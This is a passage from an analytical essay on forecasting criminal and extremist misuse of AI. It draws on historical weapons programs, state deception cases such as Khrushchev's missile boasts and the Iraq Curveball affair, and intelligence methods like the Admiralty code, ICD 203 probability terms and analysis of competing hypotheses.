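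Researchers can also get higher scores by predicting an easier event. Dark Reading (2022) reported on a model that identified 60% of the flaws that would get a working exploit, with 86% precision. But a working exploit may never be used in an attack. In the Twitter study, attackers were known to have used fewer than one in ten of the flaws that had a public demonstration exploit. PromptLock was a similar case in AI.

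Predictions have improved where researchers can observe many attacks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports an 82% improvement over earlier versions of a public system that estimates the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw within 30 days. The 2023 version uses a model built on 6.4 million observed attempts, but forecasters of AI misuse have no comparable data.

Studies are hard to compare even when data is plentiful. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) points out that whether a flaw counts as exploited depends on how long researchers watch it and who maintains the list. "Operationally useful AI" is much harder to define than an attack on a numbered flaw. Forum posts about AI are also vaguer than posts that name a flaw, so their likelihood ratios are probably below 6.4 in most cases.

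### Five weapons programs

Software flaws are a good test of short-term warnings, but forecasters have to use history to see how reliable signals are when an adversary spends years on a weapon it has never had. A signal from a weapons program can be accurate about intent, feasibility (whether the actor can make the weapon work) and the date. The table splits one of the five cases in two because the group had very different results with two kinds of weapon.

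| Case | What was said | What was bought, built or staffed | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological weapons | Sermons about a coming Armageddon | Trained scientists and laboratories, from 1990 | Several attempts, with no known deaths | None, because the program never succeeded |
| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical weapons | Sermons that mentioned nerve gas, by 1993 | Trained chemists, front companies and a dedicated plant | Deadly attacks in June 1994 and March 1995 | About a year before the first deaths |
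| German uranium project | Advice in 1942 that a bomb would take years | A modest research program | No German bomb, but American bombs in August 1945 | About three years between the advice and Hiroshima |
| American bomb, as inferred by Flyorov | Nothing, as leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission | Nothing that Flyorov could see | First test in July 1945 | A little over three years from Flyorov's letter |
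| Soviet Biopreparat | Official denials of any biological weapons program | Civilian-looking institutes with tens of thousands of staff | A defector revealed its scale in 1989 | None, since the program was about 15 years old by then |
| Islamic State drones | Propaganda filmed from drones, from 2014 | Purchase lists and mission forms, from 2015 | A deadly drone attack in October 2016 | About a year in the records, but none for the public |

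### Ambition, expertise and failure

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming. It was wealthy and attracted graduates of good universities, including scientists. After its candidates lost badly in the parliamentary election of February 1990, it began working on biological weapons. Its attempts to use them over the next few years are not known to have killed anyone. Its chemical program started later but killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

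The signals correctly indicated intent but were a poor guide to feasibility. A group that preaches about the end of the world may never hurt anyone, but few peaceful groups also set up front companies and secret laboratories. The two programs shared a leader, a source of money and a supply of educated recruits, so a forecaster who knew only these facts could not have told which one would work.

Knowing what the leaders privately expected might have made the forecast worse. They ordered several biological attacks, which suggests that they expected at least some to succeed. A forecaster who adopted their view in 1990 would have predicted mass deaths from a biological weapon within months. A forecaster could make the same mistake about an extremist group that hires programmers and orders its members to plan attacks with AI. The hiring would be good evidence that the group wants to use AI, but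 the group could be wrong about what its programmers can achieve.

Outsiders had a much clearer warning before the Tokyo attack. On 1 January 1995, 11 weeks earlier, a Japanese newspaper reported that investigators had found chemical traces near one of Aum's compounds. But Aum had already killed people in Matsumoto by then, so the report could help predict only further attacks. Nobody could have predicted the date of the Tokyo attack from the group's scientific progress, because the timing also depended on the police. Aum's leaders expected police raids within days and apparently hoped to disrupt them.

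The German physicists made the opposite error about feasibility. Germany began military research on uranium in 1939, but by early 1942 its army had concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the bomb with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later recalled learning that it was years away. The government kept funding reactor research but never started a large effort to build a bomb.

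The physicists' advice was correct as a forecast about Germany, which surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb or even a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. But it was wrong about what was possible. The United States, which had spent far more money and employed far more people, tested a bomb two months later and used two against Japan in August, little more than three years after Heisenberg's meeting with Speer.

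The advice may also have been partly self-fulfilling, since a government that expects no bomb has little reason to fund one. Historians still disagree about how far technical mistakes, moral doubts and a shortage of resources each shaped the project. The main lesson for forecasters is that an adversary's pessimism can be good evidence about its own program but a poor guide to a richer rival's. When Chinese military experts doubt that an AI system will work, for example, their doubts may reflect the People's Liberation Army's data and testing more than the limits of AI.

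After the war, British intelligence held ten German scientists at a country house called Farm Hall and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, several of them, including Heisenberg, at first doubted the news. They didn't know they were being recorded and had no reason to put on a show, so the recordings are good evidence of what they had believed, even though that belief was mistaken. Similarly, a leaked chat in which hackers dismiss AI may show what they really believe, but they could still be wrong.

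### Silence and official secrecy

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and well-known American physicists who had published on fission a few years earlier now seemed to publish nothing on it. Flyorov concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build a bomb.

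Georgy Flyorov was right that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. His inference from the missing fission papers was strong because he knew what normal publication looked like. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics in 1939, and he could name the people who should have been writing about it. A forecaster who notices that forum users have gone quiet about an AI tool rarely knows this much, and the users may simply have lost interest.

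The silence about fission was less conclusive than it seems in hindsight. Many physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar, which would also have reduced the number of papers. Some had begun withholding their results in 1940, mainly to keep them from Germany, before the American government committed to building a bomb. Anyone who drew Flyorov's conclusion when the silence began would have been too early. The silence was good evidence that physicists considered fission important for the war, but not of how close anyone was to a weapon.

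Flyorov's letter also did less to start the Soviet program than popular accounts suggest. Soviet spies had already obtained reports on British atomic research in 1941, which were more direct evidence and covered feasibility as well as intent. The Soviet government restarted atomic research in September 1942, but the sequence of events does not show how much the letter contributed.

Biopreparat shows how a state can hide a large weapons program even when some of its buildings and staff are in plain view. The Soviet government created the organisation in the early 1970s, at about the time it signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Biopreparat looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business and did some civilian work, which gave it an ordinary explanation for its laboratories, equipment and scientific recruits. A forecaster who saw its purchases would have had to assign them a low likelihood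 ratio, because a real vaccine company would have made many of them too.

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected an accident at a military site. Outside experts disagreed for years, and some found the official explanation plausible. The American suspicion was correct, as the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. But analysts could not tell from one accident how large the Soviet biological weapons program was.

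Much of that knowledge came from people who had worked inside the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Kanatzhan Alibekov, one of the organisation's most senior officials, left for the United States in 1992. They gave outsiders good evidence of intent and ability, but only long after the program had begun. Public denials had been worthless as evidence, and the lack of visible weapons almost as misleading. A state AI program for hacking would be even easier to hide, since it can run on ordinary computers.

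### Purchasing records from the Islamic State

The Islamic State's drone program left the clearest written evidence of the five cases. Researchers obtained internal documents from Iraq, some dating from 2015, including lists of parts to buy and standard forms on which drone crews recorded their missions. They showed that the group had an organised program with regular supplies. In October 2016 an explosive drone killed two Kurdish fighters near Mosul, and by early 2017 the group was often using drones to drop small bombs.

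These records accurately reflected the group's intent and were fairly good evidence of feasibility. The group was buying and adapting commercial products that already worked, so it faced fewer unknowns than Aum's biologists or the German physicists. It had also been filming from drones since at least 2014. An analyst who combined the purchases, the forms and the videos could reasonably have predicted that the group would try to use drones as weapons, but would have been much less certain about when.

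The public could not have made that forecast, because researchers published the documents in January 2017, three months after the deadly attack near Mosul. The group's suppliers, or an intelligence agency that intercepted the orders, might have had a year's notice. Lead time therefore has to start on the day a forecaster could have seen the signal, which may be long after the adversary produced it.

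Of the five cases, this one is the most like criminals' use of AI. Both involve a cheap commercial product that ordinary buyers already use and that an attacker can test without having to build it. Orders for such a product are better evidence of feasibility than orders for a weapon that no one in the group has ever made, but they are weaker evidence of intent, because most people who buy drones or chatbots have harmless plans. A purchase list found among a violent group's records removes much of the doubt about intent.

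### Why famous cases give no error rate

In these cases, people's words and purchases were usually a better guide to intent than to feasibility, and they never fixed a date. This pattern should not be turned into a percentage, because the cases are not a representative sample. Historians and journalists write about Aum Shinrikyo, Biopreparat and the German project partly because they surprised somebody. Mistaken alarms about Iraqi weapons and Soviet missiles are famous for the same reason. A small sect that talked of mass murder, recruited a chemist and then broke up without hurting anyone is rarely written about.

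This makes it impossible to calculate a likelihood ratio from the five famous cases. They can suggest how often successful weapons programs recruited scientists beforehand, but not how often groups recruited scientists without going on to build a working weapon. Recruitment is a very strong signal if 1% of harmless groups do it and a weak one if 30% do, and the five cases are compatible with either figure.

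The choice of cases can also distort lead times. After an attack, investigators look back for the first sign of it and may find a sermon or a purchase from years before. They rarely look for similar sermons and purchases by groups that did nothing, so the early sign seems more distinctive than it was. The dark AI advertisements of 2023 also seem like clearer signs in hindsight than they were.

The studies of software flaws avoid this problem because they include flaws with no recorded attack. Almukaynizi's data cover 12,292 of these, which make it possible to calculate the likelihood ratio of 6.4. Researchers could do the same for AI misuse by listing every group that advertises for AI developers in a given month, without first checking which are dangerous, and following them all for two years. Unlike the story of Aum Shinrikyo, the results would include the false alarms.

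## Boasting, concealment and borrowed expectations

Unlike most people who mention a software flaw online, some adversaries want to mislead forecasters, and others mislead them without trying. A weak actor may bluff by claiming to be strong, and a strong one may conceal its strength by staying quiet. An adversary may also borrow an expectation by repeating what its enemies fear, and its enemies' forecasters may then mistake their own warning for new evidence.

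### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs was under way. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

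In the first half of 1959, two papers by CIA analysts accepted as fact that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, according to an essay by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In a joint estimate the next year, the US Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the Air Force about 200, and the CIA a number in between. In fact, the United States was ahead throughout. The Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, by the Arms Control Association's count. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four.

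Khrushchev's bluff worked partly because it exaggerated a real success, and Soviet secrecy kept outsiders from checking it. Believing it also gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more missiles and opposition politicians a reason to accuse the president of weakness. Many people also misread the estimates, which until January 1960 described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it would build. Forecasters of AI misuse make the same mistake if they treat what a model can do as a prediction of what criminals will do with it.

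The Americans uncovered the bluff with evidence that Khrushchev did not control. In August 1960 their first fully successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights had. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that senior generals considered Khrushchev's claims a bluff. Even then the argument was hard to settle, because analysts had to show that a huge country did not have the missiles. Day describes Air Force analysts insisting that large numbers could be in areas nobody had yet photographed. The official estimate fell in September 1961.

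### When a boast should lower the forecast

If capable actors boast with probability *a* and incapable ones with probability *b*, the likelihood ratio of a boast is *a*/*b*. A boast therefore lowers the forecast whenever incapable actors boast more often.

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.6 (invented figures), the ratio is 0.5. A 10% forecast has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The boast halves those odds to 0.056, which is a probability of about 5%. Silence has a ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and raises the same forecast to about 16%, provided that the forecaster would have heard any boast.

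Incapable actors may well boast more than capable ones. A gang with a working AI tool attracts the police and rivals by talking about it, while a gang without one has less to lose and may gain customers or frighten victims. But the forum boast in the earlier ransomware example had a ratio of 1.33, because the example assumed that capable groups boast more often (80% against 60%). A forecaster can't tell from the boast which assumption is right. One who finds both equally plausible should average the probabilities, which gives a ratio of 0.55/0.60, or 0.92. The forecast then falls only from 10% to about 9%.

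### Why rivals learn little from each other's words

When a statement takes no effort to make and carries no penalty if false, how much it can reveal depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, such as the sender's own strength. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, then in equilibrium (where neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour) the sender in effect divides the possible values into bands and reveals only which band contains the true one.

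If a receiver believed precise messages, the sender would have a reason to exaggerate slightly every time, so the receiver can't trust them. The receiver can sometimes trust a message that gives only a broad range, because claiming the next range up would exaggerate by more than the sender wants.

In a simple version of the model, every strength from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to overestimate the true strength by a fixed number of points. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the receiver's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

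| Overestimate the sender wants | Most bands that messages can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 |

If the sender wants its strength overestimated by 10 points, it can credibly reveal only whether that strength is below or above 30. The receiver's best estimates are then 15 and 65, the middles of the two bands. A sender with a strength of exactly 30 wants the receiver to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates, so it gains nothing by switching messages. At 25 points or more, there is only one band, and the message carries no information. The table gives maximums because a receiver may ignore every message, and the sender then has no reason to send informative ones.

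Crawford and Sobel thus support the earlier point that a leader's words to subordinates, who share the leader's interests, are more informative than the same words in public. However, their model assumes that the receiver knows how much the sender wants to exaggerate and allows for it. The CIA analysts of 1959 did not know this about Khrushchev, and they accepted his claim without discounting it.

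### Iraq before 2003

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq concealed its weapons programs. American intelligence agencies judged in November 1990 that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated program. After the war they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one. They had also estimated that Iraq had up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to producing more than 30,000. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry, describes how strongly this surprise influenced later estimates.

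Iraq then secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. A CIA review quoted by Time adds that Iraqi leaders chose to eliminate the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models in which senders can withhold proof but cannot lie. In these models, an innocent party has every reason to show its proof, so withholding it looks like guilt. Iraq looked guilty partly because it had destroyed the proof that its weapons were gone.

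Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected in August 1995. Iraq admitted much of what it had done before the war, and Saddam ordered officials to cooperate fully with United Nations inspectors. Many officials still behaved as if they had something to hide. The CIA review found that Iraq's clumsy but genuine attempts at openness only strengthened the belief that it was still concealing weapons.

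After his capture, Saddam told the FBI that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing and deterred, according to the National Security Archive (2013). This is plausible, since Iran was hostile and would have learned of anything Iraq made clear to weapons inspectors. But Saddam had been defeated by then, and had reasons to present confusion as strategy.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) puts more weight on a dilemma Iraq's leaders faced. Further admissions made other countries less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. Both accounts can be partly true, but they have different implications for a forecaster, because Iraq's behaviour was a message under the first, while under the second much of it was a mixture of fear, habit and disobedience that outsiders read as a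 message.

Saddam also thought the CIA was far better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If he assumed the Americans already knew his weapons were gone, being ambiguous about them would have seemed much safer than it was.

In October 2002 American agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They also believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear program and probably had chemical stockpiles. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no revived nuclear program and no substantial chemical stockpiles. The WMD Commission considered the analysts' suspicion reasonable given Iraq's record, but faulted them for turning it into a presumption and demanding proof that the weapons did not exist.

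Better access to Iraqi officials might not have helped, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy weapons. A general outside that group could have given a spy an honest but wrong answer.

### How Curveball misled American analysts

Most of the evidence for the biological weapons came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq made them in mobile laboratories. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his accounts to the US Defense Department but refused to let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the department circulated almost 100 reports from him. Its officials thought their job was only to pass the reports on, and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts found him credible because his account was detailed, technically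 plausible and consistent with what they already believed.

The WMD Commission lists several warnings that they explained away or did not act on:

- In May 2000 an American who briefly met Curveball noticed a hangover, and also excellent English, which the foreign service had said he did not speak.
- By early 2001 the foreign service was calling him "out of control" and could not find him.
- Images of the site that he had described showed a wall across the path his mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them.
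- In April 2002 a second foreign service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it thought much of his information was true.
- In autumn 2002 a representative of the service that held him told a CIA official privately that he might be a fabricator, and added that the service would deny saying so.

The official estimate cited several sources for its claim about mobile laboratories, but the sources other than Curveball had supplied one report each. One of them later took back his story. American officials had already identified another as a fabricator but failed to withdraw his report, and analysts used it again. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004, more than a year after the invasion of Iraq.

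These errors don't by themselves explain the war. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, stresses the importance of phony intelligence in its origins, while Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, describes a continuing dispute among scholars over whether to emphasise security fears or American dominance. Whichever side is right, the failure shows that a forecaster who checks only whether the adversary is lying can still be deceived by someone else. Curveball was not working for Saddam, and Iraq would have been better off if nobody had believed him.

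### Al-Qaeda and its enemies' warnings

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote to the group's military chief about biological and chemical weapons. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy they were to make. A journalist later found the message on a computer bought in Kabul.

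The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests a possible source of the idea. In November 1997 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and warned that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan.

George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026), in *The Washington Quarterly*, describes al-Qaeda's longstanding ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty. These accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda already wanted such weapons and its enemies' warnings directed it towards biological ones. A single message can't show how much difference the warnings made.

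Al-Qaeda acted on the idea, starting a program in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The scientist it recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. A successor was working at a laboratory in Kandahar when the American-led invasion of 2001 forced the group to abandon it. American investigators later concluded that the program was further along than intelligence agencies had thought, but it never produced a weapon.

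The message was therefore good evidence of intent but almost no evidence that the weapons were easy to make. Al-Zawahiri had taken that belief from his enemies, so an American analyst who cited him as confirmation would have been repeating American officials' own claim. The pro-Islamic State post about making intelligence agencies' "nightmares into reality" is weak evidence about AI for the same reason. To detect a borrowed expectation, a forecaster has to find the earliest public version of the claim and check whether the adversary has added anything from experience, such as a failed trial or a price.

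### Misleading signals about AI

Most false claims about AI on criminal forums are aimed at other criminals, but they can also mislead forecasters. From January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams, often by sellers who pretended to resell access to Claude. Forecasters who count these advertisements as evidence of access will overestimate the supply of accounts. The fake offers are still weak evidence that criminals value Claude, because scammers choose bait that people want.

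Propaganda is even less informative. An extremist group wants its enemies to overestimate it and its followers to feel confident, so its interests are almost completely opposed to a forecaster's. This is the case in the model's last row, so a group's claim to have mastered AI should hardly change the forecast in either direction unless there is a record of how often such groups make that claim when they have the ability and when they don't.

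Chatbots have also made it easy to look knowledgeable. Hughes and colleagues found forum members using them to gain reputation, often by posting long, bullet-pointed explanations of basic security concepts. Other members complained that they came for human conversation. Some forum administrators added chatbots that expanded on news bulletins, and one owner was apparently banning critics. All of this text inflates counts of posts about hacking and AI without anyone having tried anything.

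AI also makes reputation easier to fake. Hundreds of useful-looking posts used to take months to write, and a chatbot can now produce them in an afternoon. It can't make a new account four years old, so forecasters should give more weight to an account's age and completed sales than to the number or polish of its posts. Writing style is also becoming a poor guide, because so many members now use AI to improve their writing that their posts sound alike.

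Other threads repeat what the security industry has already published. Most forum discussion of AI in corporate fraud did this. Sophos describes a forum administrator who started a long discussion by posting about the attacker who used Claude against Mexican government networks. An analyst could easily count that thread as evidence of criminal interest in AI-assisted intrusion and publish the count, which forum members could then discuss in new threads.

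It is harder to judge a member called GhostVibe, who claimed to be finding more AI-assisted malware in samples they had analysed. If true, this would be independent evidence. But security companies had for years been describing the improvements GhostVibe claimed, such as better phishing and faster adaptation to defences. The post would be much stronger evidence if GhostVibe had said how many samples there were and what had changed in them.

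Security companies and journalists can exaggerate a product more than its makers do. When WormGPT's developers admitted how little they had added, they also complained that the press had misrepresented WormGPT.

### Whether to publish the indicators

An indicator is an observable event, chosen in advance, that should change a forecast if it happens. If forecasters publish their indicators, adversaries can learn to fake or hide them. Hughes and colleagues found good evidence that criminals already do something similar with automated accounts. They add random delays and human activity to hide the regular patterns that social media companies look for, and they now use AI to help. The simulated campaign of fake tweets described earlier shows that someone could corrupt a public stream of warnings with few resources.

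Still, an adversary needs a reason to mislead analysts. A seller of stolen accounts gains nothing by shifting an analyst's estimate from 20% to 30%. A state might gain a great deal, either by boasting to frighten a rival, as Khrushchev did, or by hiding a program until it is ready. Hiding is usually the greater danger, because an agency can just stop publishing its procurement notices once it learns that analysts read them.

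Outsiders can't check whether secret indicators work or whether the forecaster changed them after the event. A reasonable compromise is to publish indicators that are hard to fake, such as confirmed use in break-ins, and to keep the exact sources and thresholds for easily faked ones private until the forecast has been scored. Forecasters could give a dated copy to a third party in the meantime. They should be most careful with dramatic claims about how easy an attack would be. Al-Zawahiri's message suggests that such claims can give an adversary an idea, while a list of things to count in job advertisements is unlikely to.

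### Checks for deception

Analysts can ask six questions about a suspicious signal. The table applies them to two historical cases and to an AI tool on a criminal forum.

| Check | Khrushchev's claims | Curveball's reports | A forum seller's AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive: who gains if people believe it? | The Soviet Union, by looking stronger | An asylum seeker, by seeming useful | The seller, through sales |
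| Opportunity: can a false message reach the forecaster? | Yes, through speeches and the press | Yes, through a foreign service | Yes, because anyone can post |
| Means: can the sender make it believable? | A real missile test and strict secrecy | An engineer's technical detail | A chatbot's fluent text |
| Past practice: has the sender misled people before? | Repeated boasts since 1957 | Inconsistent reports and erratic behaviour | Depends on the seller, but many dark AI sellers have |
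| Control: who decides what the forecaster sees? | The Soviet state | The foreign service | The seller |
| Independent evidence: does anything outside the sender's control agree? | No, satellites found few missiles | No, images showed a wall in the way | Unknown until buyers or victims confirm it |

The questions about motive, opportunity, means and past practice show only whether deception is possible. Iraq's honest disclosures after 1995 would have looked suspect on all four, because Saddam had the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, and a long record of lying. Independent evidence is the best test of whether a particular claim is false, but it is usually the hardest to get.

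Suspicious analysts can also explain away any evidence, including independent evidence. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story for a nuclear program, although the tubes exactly matched rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". A CIA memorandum even treated years of fruitless searches for mobile laboratories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

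That last step violates Bayes' rule. Suppose Iraq would have hidden such laboratories so well that each search had only a 10% chance of finding one. A failed search would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, because searches would fail 90% of the time if the laboratories existed and every time if they did not. Ten independent failures would cut the odds to about 35% of their starting value. If one hiding method defeated every search, the failures would count for much less. But more skilful hiding only brings the ratio closer to 1, never above it, so it can't turn a failed search into evidence that the laboratories exist.

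The same rule applies to boasts and silence on forums. If a boast about AI raises the forecast, the absence of a boast must lower it, at least slightly, and vice versa. A forecaster who treats boasting as proof of ability and silence as proof of secrecy will raise the forecast whatever happens. Writing down *a* and *b* before reading the forum prevents this.

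## How intelligence analysts weight what adversaries say

Analysts can use checks for deception to decide when to be suspicious of a statement, but not how much weight to give it. Intelligence services have standard methods for weighting statements, and researchers have tested several of them. The results are mostly disappointing, but they suggest which parts of the methods a forecaster of AI misuse should copy.

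### Grading a forum post

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
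| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

In March 2026, the forum member Snow announced a marketplace that would use machine learning to sort stolen company data. The letter in the post's rating should reflect how often Snow's past information proved accurate. An analyst who has never checked any of it should choose F, but another might treat four years of posts and 600 positive reactions as a track record and choose C. The claim is plausible and no independent source has confirmed it, so 3 is a reasonable number, which makes the full rating F3 or C3.

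If buyers described the sorting from their own experience, the number could rise to 1. Ten news articles about the announcement should not raise it, because they look independent but go back to one source, a problem called circular reporting.

Even a grade of A1 would establish only that Snow's marketplace uses machine learning. A forecaster would still have to estimate the likelihood ratio of that signal. The number in the grade also depends partly on whether the report fits what analysts already believe, so someone who marks down a report for being surprising and then combines it with a low prior counts the same doubt twice.

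Under the code's rules, officers should choose the letter and the number independently. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested whether 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course treated the two as independent. Ten did, while the other 27 expected a report with a good letter to have a good number too. Their expectation is sensible, because a reliable source's reports should be true more often. But because the two ratings are related, anyone who reads the B and the 2 in a B2 rating as separate evidence will trust the report too much.

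The captains also disagreed about what the grades meant. When they had only the letter C, some gave the report a 40% chance of being true and others 80%. When they had both grades, they put more weight on the number, lowering their estimate about as much for a drop of one number as for a drop of two letters. Samet excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so disagreement in a working office may be wider.

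Samet also describes an earlier field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports were graded, and about three-quarters of those were graded B2. A grade shared by so many of the graded reports does little to help an analyst choose between them. Joseph and Corkill, in *Information Evaluation*, mention a wider concern that analysts evaluate sources cursorily.

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who have studied the code for Canada's defence research agency, criticise its labels as imprecise. "Usually reliable", for instance, has no stated minimum. In a later experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts compared an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) with a confirmed report from an unreliable one (E1). They rated E1 as more likely to be accurate but A5 as more trustworthy, so the wording of the question changed which report ranked higher. A sample of 175 members of the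 public showed broadly similar patterns, which suggests that professional training made little difference.

Samet proposed replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. That would suit forum posts, since analysts could later check whether about 60% of the claims they had rated at 60% were true.

### Probability words and source descriptions

In 1961 American military planners who privately put the chances of the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba at about 30% told President Kennedy that it had a "fair chance" of success. Kennedy took this as encouragement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, now tries to prevent such misunderstandings by attaching numbers to words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203, sets out this scale:

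| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the invented ransomware example, the forecast that a group would use an agentic tool began at 10%, or "very unlikely". A boast raised it to 13%, still "very unlikely", while hiring AI developers raised it to 36%, or "unlikely". A forecast can also rise from 20% to 45%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, and still be called "unlikely". A forecaster who wants to learn from a series of weak signals should therefore record the number as well as the word.

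ICD 203 also separates likelihood, the probability of an event, from confidence, how good the analyst considers the evidence and reasoning behind that probability. An analyst might write that a closed criminal group is unlikely to use AI agents this year, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because nobody outside the group can see its messages. The directive forbids putting the two in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers.

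Likelihood and confidence are hard to keep separate. Someone who gives an event a 99% chance can hardly claim low confidence, since there is almost no room for the true figure to be higher. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, American agencies still lacked an unequivocal definition of confidence levels after about 15 years of revised guidance.

The directive's rules on sources are more useful for assessing adversaries' statements. Analysts should describe a source's access, expertise, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and any chance of deception. They should also separate what the source reported from their own assumptions, and name indicators that would change their judgement. For a seller's post about an AI tool, an analyst would state that the seller profits if buyers believe the post, that nobody has tested the tool, and that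 evidence of repeat customers would be a reason to raise the forecast.

Analysts often ignore the scale. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that they used a wide variety of phrases and left out some of the official ones. A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments estimated in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, and proposed cutting its seven categories to four. Four categories would be easier to use, but a forecast could then change even more without moving to a different category.

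### Comparing explanations of the same evidence

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, developed analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting support for it. The method has five main steps:

1. List every plausible explanation.
2. List the evidence, including things that are missing.
3. Mark whether each item fits each explanation, and set aside items that fit them all.
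4. Favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.
5. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and list future events that would change it.

The matrix below applies the method to an invented ransomware group.

| Evidence | Uses an agentic tool in real intrusions | Is still testing one | Only claims to have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group boasts about the tool on a forum | Fits | Fits | Fits |
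| It has paid an AI developer for six months | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| In a leaked chat, the developer says the tool keeps failing | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Investigators found no sign of agents in three break-ins | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Items against | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The boast is consistent with every explanation, so the analyst sets it aside. Testing is the best explanation because none of the evidence counts against it. Heuer's method gives the boast no weight, as Bayes' rule would, without requiring the analyst to estimate probabilities.

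But the matrix treats weak and strong evidence alike. Suppose investigators examine three break-ins by the same group and find no sign of an agentic tool. If they miss such tools half the time, this result would have only a 12.5% chance of occurring if the group had used one in every break-in, so it is strong evidence that the group was not using one. If they miss them 90% of the time, the chance rises to 73%, and the same result is weak evidence. The matrix has the same entry, "does not fit", in both cases. It also leaves out the base rate, so an explanation that is rarely true gets the same starting weight as a common one.

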